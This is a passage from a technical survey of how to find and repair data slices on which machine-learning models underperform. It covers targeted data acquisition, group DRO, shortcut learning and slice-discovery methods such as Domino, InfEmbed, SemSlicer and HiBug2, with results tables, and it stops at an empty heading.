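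Slice Tuner therefore spends the budget in stages. It tracks the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest slice divided by that of the smallest, and stops to re-estimate the curves before the ratio changes too much. Suppose two slices hold 10 examples each, and the solver recommends buying 10 more for one and 40 more for the other. That would raise the ratio from 1 to 2.5. If the ratio may change by at most 1 per stage, Slice Tuner buys only 5 and 20, which brings the ratio to 2, and then fits new curves. This limit can stay fixed, grow by a constant or double at each stage. A fixed limit gave slightly better results but took more rounds of training.

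### Slice Tuner against simpler rules

Tae and Whang compared Slice Tuner with two simple rules. Equal allocation adds the same number of examples to every slice, while water filling adds examples to the smaller slices until all are the same size. The rules give the same result when the slices start out the same size, as in this table. The budget was 3,000, or 300 for the census data. The "difference" columns show the average gap between a slice's loss and the loss on the whole dataset.

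| Dataset | Loss at start | Loss, simple rules | Loss, Slice Tuner | Difference at start | Difference, simple rules | Difference, Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Clothing and digits | 0.301 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.147 |
| Faces | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Census | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

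Most of the reduction in loss came from simply having more data. On clothing, the simple rules lowered the loss by 0.117, and Slice Tuner lowered it by 0.131. Slice Tuner had a larger advantage in evening out the slices, cutting the average difference by 0.110, compared with 0.053 for the simple rules. It also did better than both rules when the slices started at different sizes.

For three of the datasets, Tae and Whang only simulated buying data, by releasing examples they already had. For the faces, they paid online workers 4 cents for each photograph of a given group that the workers found on the web, then removed duplicates and obvious mistakes. Workers took an average of 68 seconds to find a photograph of a Black man and 105 seconds to find one of an Indian woman, so Tae and Whang set the relative prices at 1 and 1.5. This test was the most realistic but the least conclusive, because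 Slice Tuner's loss was 0.007 lower than that of the simple rules, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty.

Slice Tuner still worked when its learning curves were poor. Starting from 30 clothing images per slice and a budget of 500, it reached a loss of 0.475, compared with 0.508 for the simple rules. But every experiment used 500 labelled validation examples per slice. A team with 30 training examples of a rare case is unlikely to have another 500 for validation. If it did, moving some of them into training might help more than carefully choosing what new data to collect.

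On the clothing data, with a budget of 6,000, raising λ from 0 to 10 lowered the average difference between slices from 0.160 to 0.112 but increased the loss from 0.284 to 0.317. With λ at 10, five of the ten slices received no new data.

### Repairs that need no new data

Reweighting makes the errors in a chosen slice count for more during training. It is quick to try, but giving 20 photographs ten times the weight adds no new scenes, so a flexible model may memorise the photographs. Slice-based learning, described in the previous section, instead gives each slice its own extra layers.

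Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on a group that makes up 95% of the data and 0.9 on the rest, while a second model has losses of 0.2 and 0.3. The first model is better under ordinary training, because its average loss is 0.14 and the second's is 0.205, but the second is better under group DRO because its worst loss is 0.3 rather than 0.9.

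Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that training to minimise loss on the worst group fails in large networks without further changes. Such networks can fit every training example, which leaves almost no training loss to reduce in any group. To prevent this, they stopped training early or penalised large weights much more than usual. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 points on three tasks, and average accuracy remained high.

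Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compared group DRO with two related methods. Just Train Twice gives more weight to the examples that a first model got wrong. Deep feature reweighting keeps a trained network and refits only its last layer on balanced data. All the methods in the table except ordinary training need group labels, at least for choosing their settings. The figures are accuracy on the worst group:

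| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 74.1 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 92.2 |
| Cars (UrbanCars) | 20.0 | 71.2 | 80.5 | 86.9 |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 44.8 | 49.8 | 87.6 | 89.9 |
| Dogs (Spawrious, easier version) | 55.1 | 53.7 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| Dogs (Spawrious, harder version) | 34.1 | 26.6 | 40.2 | 44.1 |

Group DRO and refitting the last layer helped on every dataset, often by a large amount, so they are worth trying before buying more data. Just Train Twice reduced performance on the worst group, slightly on one version of the dog data and clearly on the other.

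None of these methods can make up for examples missing from the training data. Alavi also trained a network to tell cats from dogs in images with four added cues, such as a coloured border, each matching the correct answer 95% of the time. All four cues mismatch in about one image in 160,000, and the training set had 8,000 images. Worst-group accuracy was 0.2% with Just Train Twice, 34% with group DRO and 44% with a refitted last layer. Training on images with randomised cues, which supplied the missing combinations, raised it to 71%.

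Rebalancing may also do little when the misleading pattern is weak. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports no substantial gain on artificial images until the pattern held in more than 85% of the relevant training cases. At 98%, rebalancing improved the model's ability to rank positive cases above negative ones by about 25 to 30 points. Results on chest X-rays varied more.

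Engineers can also search their existing training data for images like those in a failing slice. *VISLIX* did this for eight slices where a person detector failed, then trained the detector for one more pass on the images it found. A standard detection score rose from 75.4% to about 79%, whereas an extra pass over the original training data lowered it to 72.7%. The gain on new images may be smaller, because the engineers had found the slices in the same validation images used to compute these scores.

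### When a repair harms other slices

Repairing a model on one slice can also change how it performs on the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied this with shortcuts, which are features that accompany the right answer in training but don't determine it, such as the chest drains in the first section. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto backgrounds. City cars usually appear on a street beside an object such as a fire hydrant, and country cars on a rural road beside an animal such as a cow. The background and the added object or animal each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, so both mismatch in only 0.25%.

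Li and colleagues found that many methods that reduced a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another. In Alavi's later test on UrbanCars, Just Train Twice removed the drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds but increased the drop for unusual objects to 16.4 points. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), warns that the new shortcut may be unknown and not covered by any test.

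Alavi explains the effect with a simple model in which each feature votes for or against the correct answer. A feature that matches the answer with probability p has a vote of ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 2.9 for a match rate of 95%. Suppose a bird classifier gives the bird itself 3 votes, the background 4 and a watermark 3.5. It is right when the total is above zero. To repair its reliance on backgrounds, an engineer retrains it on copies of the images with random backgrounds, which removes the background's vote:

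| Images | Total before the repair | Total after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both as usual | 3 + 4 + 3.5 = 10.5 | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 |
| Unusual background | 3 − 4 + 3.5 = 2.5 | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 |
| Unusual watermark | 3 + 4 − 3.5 = 3.5 | 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 |
| Both unusual | 3 − 4 − 3.5 = −4.5 | 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 |

The repair makes the classifier fail on images with an unusual watermark, which it used to classify correctly. The watermark's vote is still 3.5, but the background no longer outweighs it. In this model, the repair therefore exposes an existing reliance on the watermark. Alavi also proves that in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers the worst group's accuracy, though it may lower the accuracy of other groups.

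Experiments with bird photographs matched this pattern. An ordinary network was right on 66.5% of the worst group, images where both the background and the watermark were unusual. Training with random backgrounds raised that to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was unusual from 97.3% to 93.5%. The effect on overall accuracy was much less favourable than a 27-point gain and a 4-point loss suggest, because images where only the watermark was unusual were 19 times as common in training as images where both were. Randomising both the background and the watermark brought accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%.

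The harm can also be much larger. In the cat and dog images, removing one cue lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points in groups where that cue had been helping and another was still misleading. With eight cues, removing four lowered accuracy by 42 points in groups where only the remaining cues were misleading. These tests are artificial and have strong shortcuts, and *MiMu* (2025) notes that UrbanCars keeps the shortcuts at a fixed size and position. The typical harm in ordinary photographs is therefore unknown.

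Randomised images can also bring back the labelling problem, because an edit that accidentally changes the bird leaves the image with the wrong label. When Alavi replaced the bird in 5% of the edited training images, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% with only the backgrounds randomised. Checking a sample of each type of edit by hand and discarding the faulty types prevented most of this drop.

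## Clustering images and text to find unlabelled slices, from 2019

Group DRO and several other repairs in the previous section need someone to identify which examples belong to the failing group. For photographs and free text, that information often doesn't exist. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that in medical imaging, the failures that matter to patients do not always match the data developers have about each case. Researchers therefore began in 2019 to group examples by their content and check where errors are concentrated. This automatic search for error slices that nobody has specified in advance is called slice discovery. An error slice is one on which the model does worse than elsewhere by more than a chosen margin.

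### Subtypes inside a medical label

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) described a problem they called hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, some in the centre of the lung and some near its edge. If the labels do not separate these subtypes, a model can do badly on one of them while its score for the whole class stays high. They expected this where a subtype is rare, often mislabelled or hard to see, or where it lacks a feature that the model relies on.

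They measured it on three collections of X-rays for which a radiologist had labelled some of the subtypes, and compared the results for those subtypes with the results for the whole class. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model finds. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

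| Task | Measure | Whole class | A subtype that does well | A subtype that does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | With a chest drain: 0.94 | Without a drain: 0.77 |
| Abnormal bone or joint | AUC | 0.91 | Metal implants: 0.98 | Degenerative joint disease: 0.76 |
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98.1% | Moderately displaced: 100% | Subtle fractures: 90.0% |

Four-fifths of the collapsed lung cases in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall score mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The drop for joint disease is larger but matters less, because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. Bad labels probably explain part of that drop, since the original annotators had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. The hip result is based on 38 subtle fractures, and the model missed about four of them.

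Any division of a class into small groups will produce some differences in accuracy by chance. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) checked for this in the longer published version of the paper, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. They trained a model on the broad classes only. In some classes, accuracy was more than 30 points lower on the worst subclass than on the whole class. Shuffling the subclass labels within each class reduced the variance between subclasses by 66% on average, so chance accounts for roughly a third of the original variance.

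They also removed 75% of the dolphins from the training data. Accuracy on the marine mammal class fell only from 69% to 65%, but accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%.

Hidden stratification is not inevitable. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, a later study on the website of the medical AI company Harrison.ai, tested a model trained on a comprehensive set of findings. In every subgroup tested, the model's AUC for detecting collapsed lungs was no more than 0.05 below its overall AUC. A subtype may also have a high error rate because of some other property. For mammograms, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* adjusted for the overlap between race, age, breast density and visible features. After this adjustment, models were still more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion,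 in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, but neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed cases.

### K-means, GEORGE and Spotlight

Labelling subtypes takes a doctor's time, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried grouping examples automatically by their embeddings from the classifier under test. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an input, with similar inputs close together. The grouping algorithm, k-means, places k centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

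The method clusters each class separately and compares a cluster with many errors to one with few. Among images of collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster. A doctor who looked at both clusters would have a good chance of noticing the difference. The method failed for bones and joints, where degenerative disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

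*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) turned the idea into a repair method called GEORGE. It trains an ordinary model, clusters the embeddings within each class, and trains a second model with group DRO, using the clusters as the groups. Without subclass labels, this raised accuracy on the worst subclass by up to 22 points over ordinary training, but it brought no gain on ISIC, a collection of skin images. Some clusters also matched the true subclasses poorly, so the groups used for group DRO included examples from outside the subclass.

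GEORGE forms clusters without using the model's errors, so it can merge a failing subtype into a larger cluster of similar examples. *The Spotlight* (2021) instead uses the errors to search the embedding space for a compact region with a high average loss. The region must hold a minimum number of examples, which prevents the search from returning a single high-loss example. The method found failing groups without information about demographics, topics or genres. According to the paper, such a search can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that a model has none.

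### How Domino combines content and errors

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, groups examples by content and by error at the same time:

1. Turn each input into an embedding with a network such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions and places both in the same space.
2. Fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. Each group is a candidate slice.
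3. Keep the slices in which the predictions differ most from the correct outputs.
4. Find a phrase that describes each slice.

The mixture model describes slice j by its share of the data, a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, the frequencies of the correct outputs and the frequencies of the model's predictions. The fitting procedure chooses all of these to maximise

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

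Here zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ its correct output and ŷᵢ the prediction. The procedure alternates between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each slice and updating the slices to fit their likely members.

The exponent γ sets how much weight the outputs get relative to the embedding. Suppose two slices contain photographs of cyclists, and the car's model misses the cyclist in 20% of the first slice and 80% of the second. A missed cyclist is then four times as likely in the second slice. At γ = 1, that factor hardly matters, because an embedding has so many numbers. If 100 of them each fit the first slice just 15% better, and each counts separately, their combined factor is 1.15¹⁰⁰, or more than a million. At γ = 10, the default, the factor of four becomes 4¹⁰, which is also about a million. A higher γ therefore makes the errors within each slice more uniform but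 the content less similar.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average embedding for the most common class. For a slice of cars in snow, subtracting the average car embedding should leave something close to "snow". Domino then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest match. Some later methods start with a hypothesis stated in words and look for examples that fit it.

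### Testing Domino on 1,235 planted failures

Like the developers of Slice Finder, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their method on planted failures, in 1,235 settings. Each consists of a dataset, a model and at least one labelled slice on which the model is known to do badly. The data are photographs of faces and objects, chest X-rays, and recordings of brain activity (EEG). The slices fail for one of three reasons:

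- The slice is rare, making up between 1% and 10% of its class.
- The class is correlated with something else, such as birds with sky, and the slice breaks the pattern.
- Between 1% and 30% of the labels in the slice are wrong.

Some of the models are ordinary trained networks, which may also fail on slices that nobody planted. Others only simulate predictions and scatter errors at random outside the planted slice, so that slice is the only one for a search to find.

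Domino identified 36% of the slices that Eyuboglu and colleagues planted, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method, but it still missed almost two-thirds of them. The evaluation scores only the best match among the slices Domino returns, so it does not penalise the others. An engineer using Domino on a real model would have to work out which of the returned slices were real failures.

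For photographs, the slice's name or a synonym ranked first among the phrases in 35% of settings with rare slices, 41% of settings with correlations and 39% of settings with wrong labels. It ranked in the top ten about half the time.

Domino's mixture model was most useful for photographs with rare or mislabelled slices. On average, 64% of the top ten examples in the best-matching slice belonged to the planted slice (a measure called precision at 10), about twice the figure for the next-best method, GEORGE, on the same embeddings. For slices based on correlations, Domino did worse than a simple baseline that groups examples by correct output and prediction. If a model mistakes sky for birds, most of its false alarms are skies without birds, so collecting the false alarms recovers most of the slice.

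The choice of embedding also affected Domino's precision. With trained models, precision on photographs was nearly 15 points higher with embeddings from a separate, general-purpose network than with embeddings from the classifier under test. It made no difference whether the separate network had learned from captions. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a scanner took the image. If that variation causes errors, clustering the classifier's own embeddings can miss them.

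Correlations are the exception, where the classifier's own embeddings did much better. A model that relies on a chest drain has to represent the drain, which probably explains why plain k-means could separate images with drains from those without.

PlaneSpot resembles Domino but uses the classifier's own embeddings. It adds the classifier's confidence to each embedding, fits a mixture model and ranks the resulting slices by error rate multiplied by number of errors (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023, *Where Does My Model Underperform?*). A slice with 16 errors in 40 cases scores 0.4 × 16 = 6.4, while one with 30 errors in 200 cases scores 0.15 × 30 = 4.5.

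### InfEmbed and errors with the same cause

All these methods treat two errors as related if some network represents their inputs similarly. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, argue that the errors in a coherent slice should be "wrong for the same reason". Their method, InfEmbed, looks for that reason in the training data by grouping test examples if the same training examples helped or harmed the model's predictions on them.

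The influence of a training example z′ on a test example z is the change in the loss on z if someone removed z′ and retrained the model. Retraining once for every training example is impractical, so InfEmbed uses an established approximation:

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z changes with a small change in each model parameter. H describes how the training loss curves around its minimum, which determines how far the parameters would move after the removal. With 100,000 training examples, each test example would have 100,000 influences. InfEmbed compresses these into an influence embedding of about 100 numbers for each test example, then clusters the embeddings with k-means.

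A simplified case shows what ends up together. If only the network's last layer counts and H is left out, the similarity between two examples is

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

where x is the ordinary embedding, y the correct output written as zeros and ones, and p the predicted probabilities. Suppose two photographs have x · x′ = 1. If both show a cyclist and the model gives each only a 10% chance of containing one, their similarity is 1.62. A missed cyclist and an equally confident false alarm have a similarity of −1.62. A missed cyclist and one that the model detects with 90% confidence have a similarity of only 0.18. InfEmbed therefore tends to group errors of the same type on similar inputs, and there is no γ to choose.

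On the public version of Domino's test settings, InfEmbed had higher precision than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and failure type. For rare slices in photographs, InfEmbed reached 65% and Domino 40%. The exception was wrong labels in brain recordings, where Domino reached 90% and InfEmbed 81%. InfEmbed needs the model's parameters and training data, while Domino needs only its predictions and so works on a model offered through an online service.

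Wang and colleagues also tested InfEmbed on SpotCheck, a set of artificial images in which the task is to detect a square and the faults are planted. InfEmbed found 91% of the faults, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, 79% for Spotlight and 64% for Domino. But 15% of its discoveries were false, about twice the rate for PlaneSpot and Domino.

For any slice, InfEmbed can list the most harmful training examples, which helps with diagnosis. In one test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it put vine snakes and analogue clocks in the same slice. The most harmful training images all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. A person asked to describe the slice without seeing those training images would probably call it incoherent.

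In another test, Wang and colleagues added a mark to every training X-ray from one age group so that a model would learn to rely on the mark. They left the test images unmarked. InfEmbed found the resulting failure with each of three kinds of mark. About 80% of the training examples it listed as most harmful carried the mark, which would point an engineer to the cause.

A test on news stories raises a doubt about what these slices represent. The model sorted 7,600 stories into four topics and made 475 errors. Wang and colleagues identified nine slices with very low accuracy, which together held 452 stories. The model misclassified 97% of these, or about 438 stories, which made up 92% of all its errors. One slice consisted of 45 business stories that the model had classified as world news, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a country's name in the text may have caused the errors. But the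 slice contains no business stories that the model classified correctly, so we can't tell from it how often the model correctly classifies other business stories that name a country.

### Manifold compactness

Yu and colleagues include a numerical measure of coherence, called manifold compactness, directly in their search for slices. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, typically that of CLIP, then divide the number of links between a slice's members by the number of members. A slice of 50 examples with 300 internal links scores 6. The name comes from the idea that real images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible embeddings. Links between neighbours follow that surface, while a straight line between two distant images may cross empty space.

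In a set of celebrity faces, compactness was always higher for a narrower group than for the broader group containing it, such as for blond men than for all blond people. Variance, which measures how spread out the embeddings are by straight-line distance, sometimes increased for the narrower group when it should have decreased.

The search gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

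Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the loss on example i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to at most a chosen share α of the dataset, and the examples with the highest weights form the slice. Suppose the slice may hold three examples. Three unrelated errors with a loss of 2 each score 6. Three neighbours with a loss of 1.5 each score 4.5 for their losses, plus 6λ because each links to the other two. The neighbours win if λ is above 0.25.

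Because the formula uses the loss instead of the predicted class, the method also works for tasks such as locating objects in a photograph. However, the user must choose the size of the slice in advance. Adding an example never lowers the total, so the search always fills the slice to that size, even if the failing group is smaller or doesn't exist.

The table compares precision at 10 on planted slices in photographs. Wang and colleagues reported the results for InfEmbed, and Yu and colleagues reported those for manifold compactness. Both groups also ran Domino.

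| Reason for the failure | Domino (Wang) | InfEmbed | Domino (Yu) | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare slice | 40% | 65% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Correlation | 45% | 55% | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Wrong labels | 60% | 67% | 51.7% | 60.6% |

Both new methods beat Domino on every row. They can't be ranked against each other, because Domino's score for rare slices differs by more than 12 points between the two papers. The order of the older methods also varies between tests. PlaneSpot did better than Domino on SpotCheck but came last of the four methods Yu and colleagues tested, with 18% to 29%. Success on one set of planted failures is therefore only weak evidence of success on another.

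Yu and colleagues also applied their method to models without planted failures. A model that recognises blond hair was right on 76.4% of blond people but on only 33.8% of the slice their method found. All the faces they sampled from that slice were men. Accuracy on Domino's slice was almost the same, at 34.6%, but only a little over half of its sampled faces were men, so the pattern was harder to see. For a pedestrian detector, the sampled images from the failing slice were all taken at night.

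The descriptions are less certain for text. In a test on toxic comments, the model's accuracy was 25.2% in the slice and 61.2% on all toxic comments. Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from the whole class, asked for the main difference, and then checked the answer by reading the comments. They concluded that the model tends to miss toxic comments that speak very positively of minority groups. They did not report the model's accuracy on all toxic comments of that kind.

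### Whether people draw the right conclusions

An engineer who wants to collect more data or warn users has to describe a slice in words, and the description has to be true of the model. Johnson and colleagues tested this step with 15 computer science students who had some background in machine learning. The model detected objects in everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and had no deliberately planted faults. Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied 20 slices, four for each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For comparison, another 20 slices were random samples of the model's errors.

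Each student examined 12 of the 60 slices without knowing which method had produced them. They saw each slice as 20 photographs with the model's failures marked. For each slice, the student described one group on which the model seemed to do badly, ticked the photographs that fitted the description and rated how hard the description was to write. Three students described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

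Johnson and colleagues then checked the hypotheses on other photographs. They used CLIP to find images close to each description and kept up to 40 that actually matched it. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical images of the same object. They tested only the 136 hypotheses for which they found at least 15 matching images.

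Of the hypotheses that could be checked, 35% were correct with random errors, 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Because people found a real weakness about a third of the time even with random errors, Domino's benefit is the extra 38 percentage points.

The percentages depend heavily on how one looks for matching images. CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views first, and these are easier for the model. It detected broccoli in 88% of the typical images but in only 58% of all images with broccoli. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the check in two other ways:

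| Method of checking | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images against typical images of the object | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Matching images against all images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Search focused on what sets the description apart, against all images | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The order of the methods stayed the same, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than any single percentage.

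Slices from the two algorithms looked more coherent than random errors. Students' own descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs, compared with 9 for random errors, and students found the algorithms' slices easier to describe. But coherence did not predict whether a description was correct. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, almost the same as the 61% for all hypotheses about the algorithms' slices.

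The students also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' 40 slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

The study covers one model and one dataset of familiar objects. A radiologist looking at X-rays might recognise patterns that a student would miss. The instructions also required students to name a single group for each slice, although people in a pilot study had often described a slice as a mixture of two. The statistical uncertainty is probably larger than reported, because the calculation treats all the hypotheses as independent even though there are three for each slice and 12 from each student. Nobody used the hypotheses to repair the model, so the study does not show whether correct ones would lead to better repairs.

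### How a successful group can look like a failure

Johnson and colleagues think that searching for errors naturally produces misleading slices. Suppose a model detects 83% of giraffes overall and 90% of giraffes that stand beside zebras, or 180 of 200 photographs. The 20 photographs where it misses the giraffe look alike and share the same error, so an algorithm that groups photographs by both content and error can return exactly those 20. People who look at this slice see zebras and a failure in every photograph, and conclude that the model does badly on giraffes with zebras, although it does better on them than on other giraffes.

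Coherence cannot reveal the mistake, because it depends only on the photographs inside the slice. Checking the description requires all 200 photographs that fit it, and 180 of them are outside the slice. A high γ in Domino makes this kind of split more likely, because it separates missed giraffes from detected ones even when the scenes are nearly identical. The news slices from InfEmbed, with an accuracy of 3%, may have the same defect.

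A company that acted on the false description might pay for hundreds of new photographs of giraffes with zebras and gain very little. To guard against this, it can write down the description, collect new examples that fit it without looking at the model's predictions, and measure the accuracy on those. Significance tests can then establish whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Several students in the study similarly asked to see more images that matched their description. Johnson and colleagues propose tools that would let people check a hypothesis immediately and would show them counterexamples first. In the giraffe example, a few of the 180 successful detections would cast doubt on the description.

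## Naming failing slices with language models, from 2023

In the giraffe example, the search collected errors first and people described them afterwards, and their descriptions suggested a weakness that the model didn't have. Researchers can instead state a property in words, find every example that has it, and then measure the error. The slice for "a giraffe beside a zebra" then includes the giraffes that the model detected as well as those it missed, and its error rate is 10%, below the 17% for giraffes overall.

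The method needs a labeller that can recognise any property a person might write down and that ignores the model's errors. Human labellers can do this but are expensive. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to do the labelling, and often to suggest the properties too. According to *HiBug2*, an early system called AdaVision asked GPT for situations that might cause failures, then retrieved matching images to test the model on.

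### SemSlicer's yes-or-no question

SemSlicer, the tool that Yang and colleagues present in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, uses a language model as the slicing function. The user supplies a dataset and a property, such as "Muslim". SemSlicer then works in three steps:

1. It turns the property into a question, such as "Is the text related to Muslim?" A language model or a person can improve the wording.
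2. It picks eight varied texts from the dataset and has a strong model (GPT-4 Turbo in the tests) answer the question for each.
3. It gives the question and the eight answers to a smaller, cheaper model, which answers for every text in the dataset. The texts with a "yes" form the slice.

Keywords do much worse at this. A search for the word "location" found only 6% of the hotel reviews about location. A longer list of phrases found 65%, but Yang and colleagues had read 30% of those reviews to write it.

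They tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known. The table gives average F1 scores for the best automatic version and for a version in which a person edited the question:

| Dataset | Origin of the slice labels | Automatic | With a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech tests | Texts written about each group | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| Hotel reviews | Texts written about each topic | 78.7 | 85.3 |
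| Amazon reviews | Product categories | 67.4 | 73.7 |
| Online comments | Paid annotators | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| All 26 slices | | 71.6 | 75.9 |

Annotator errors partly explain SemSlicer's low score on online comments. Yang and colleagues read 40 comments that SemSlicer had put in the slice but the annotators had not, and judged that 24 of them belonged there. Slicing 6,000 comments took about 14 minutes and cost $1.70, or $9.56 with a person editing the question. They estimate that paid annotators would have cost $432.

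An imperfect slice can still reveal a failure. Classifiers did significantly worse on seven of the 26 true slices, and SemSlicer's versions of the slices identified all seven, with one false alarm. Wrongly included cases only narrow the performance gap. If SemSlicer returned the 40-case slice from the first section together with 40 ordinary cases, the error rate would fall from 40% to about 22%, still far above 3.5%. The gap also narrowed in the tests, where accuracy on comments about homosexuality was 82.8% in the slice defined by annotators' labels, 87.8% in SemSlicer's slice and 93.5% over the whole dataset.

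As with the bicycle detector in the driving example, missing members can do more harm if the classifier fails mostly on the same indirect comments that SemSlicer overlooks.

Choosing the right words for a property can also take several attempts. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained a pronoun, but had wanted texts about power imbalance between people. Writing down the new property and making three new slices took seven minutes. SemSlicer doesn't suggest properties itself, and Yang and colleagues see automatic slice discovery as one source of properties for it to check.

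### HiBug2's combinations of tags

HiBug2 has GPT suggest the attributes too, covering the main object, the background and the image as a whole. To find attributes that matter in a particular dataset, it shows GPT pairs of images and asks how they differ. It also asks what might make the task difficult, such as features that make two similar classes hard to tell apart. HiBug2 then sets a list of possible tags for each attribute and has GPT give every image one tag per attribute. A photograph of a van might get "object visibility: fully visible" and "background clutter: high".

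The result is a table, which HiBug2 can search much as SliceLine does. It discards any combination of tags with fewer than 10 images, and builds larger combinations only from those that remain. For combinations of four attributes, this was 510 times as fast as trying every combination. HiBug2 then removes any slice on which the model does better than on a broader slice containing it.

Each slice includes all the images with the right tags, so a successful group can't be mistaken for a failing one, as the giraffes were. But a slice can still look like a failure by chance. HiBug2 counts a slice as an error slice if the model's score there is more than 0.2 below its overall score. It found 1,086 error slices for a ResNet-18 classifier of five kinds of bear, which was right on 78% of a separate test set. If the classifier's true accuracy on a slice of ten images were also 78%, the slice would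 still have about a 5% chance of counting as an error slice. Many of the 1,086 slices also overlap, so they represent far fewer separate faults.

*HiBug2* compares the worst-performing tenth of slices across models. Four object detectors shared 86% of these slices on average, while three classifiers shared only 31%. The paper concludes that detectors fail mainly because some scenes are inherently difficult, and classifiers mainly because of their training data. However, because all the models were run on the same images, a few hard photographs in a small slice would lower every detector's score, even if the tags had nothing to do with the difficulty.

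The repair experiments are better evidence that the slices are useful. HiBug2 tagged a pool of new images and added those that matched the worst slices to the training data. The table compares this with its predecessor HiBug and with random images, using test images that played no part in the search. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Task | Before | Random images | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
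| Kinds of bear | 78.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 83.9 |
| Human poses | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Cars and pedestrians | 65.1 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 68.3 |

For bears, random images account for 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained. For cars and pedestrians, they account for only 0.4 of 3.2 points, so most of the gain came from choosing the images. More training images of the right kind reduced the detectors' failures, which casts doubt on the idea that those failures were inherent to the task.

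HiBug2 can also predict error slices that the validation set doesn't contain. It either replaces one tag in a known error slice with the most similar tag or asks GPT for difficult combinations of tags. The models' scores on the predicted slices were 7.6% to 64.6% lower than their overall scores, depending on the task and the prediction method.

According to the paper, GPT sometimes assigns the wrong tag, but a few mistakes should barely change a slice's average. That is reasonable for large slices, but in a slice of ten images, two wrongly tagged ones can change the accuracy by 20 points, which is the whole margin.

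### LADDER's hypotheses from captions

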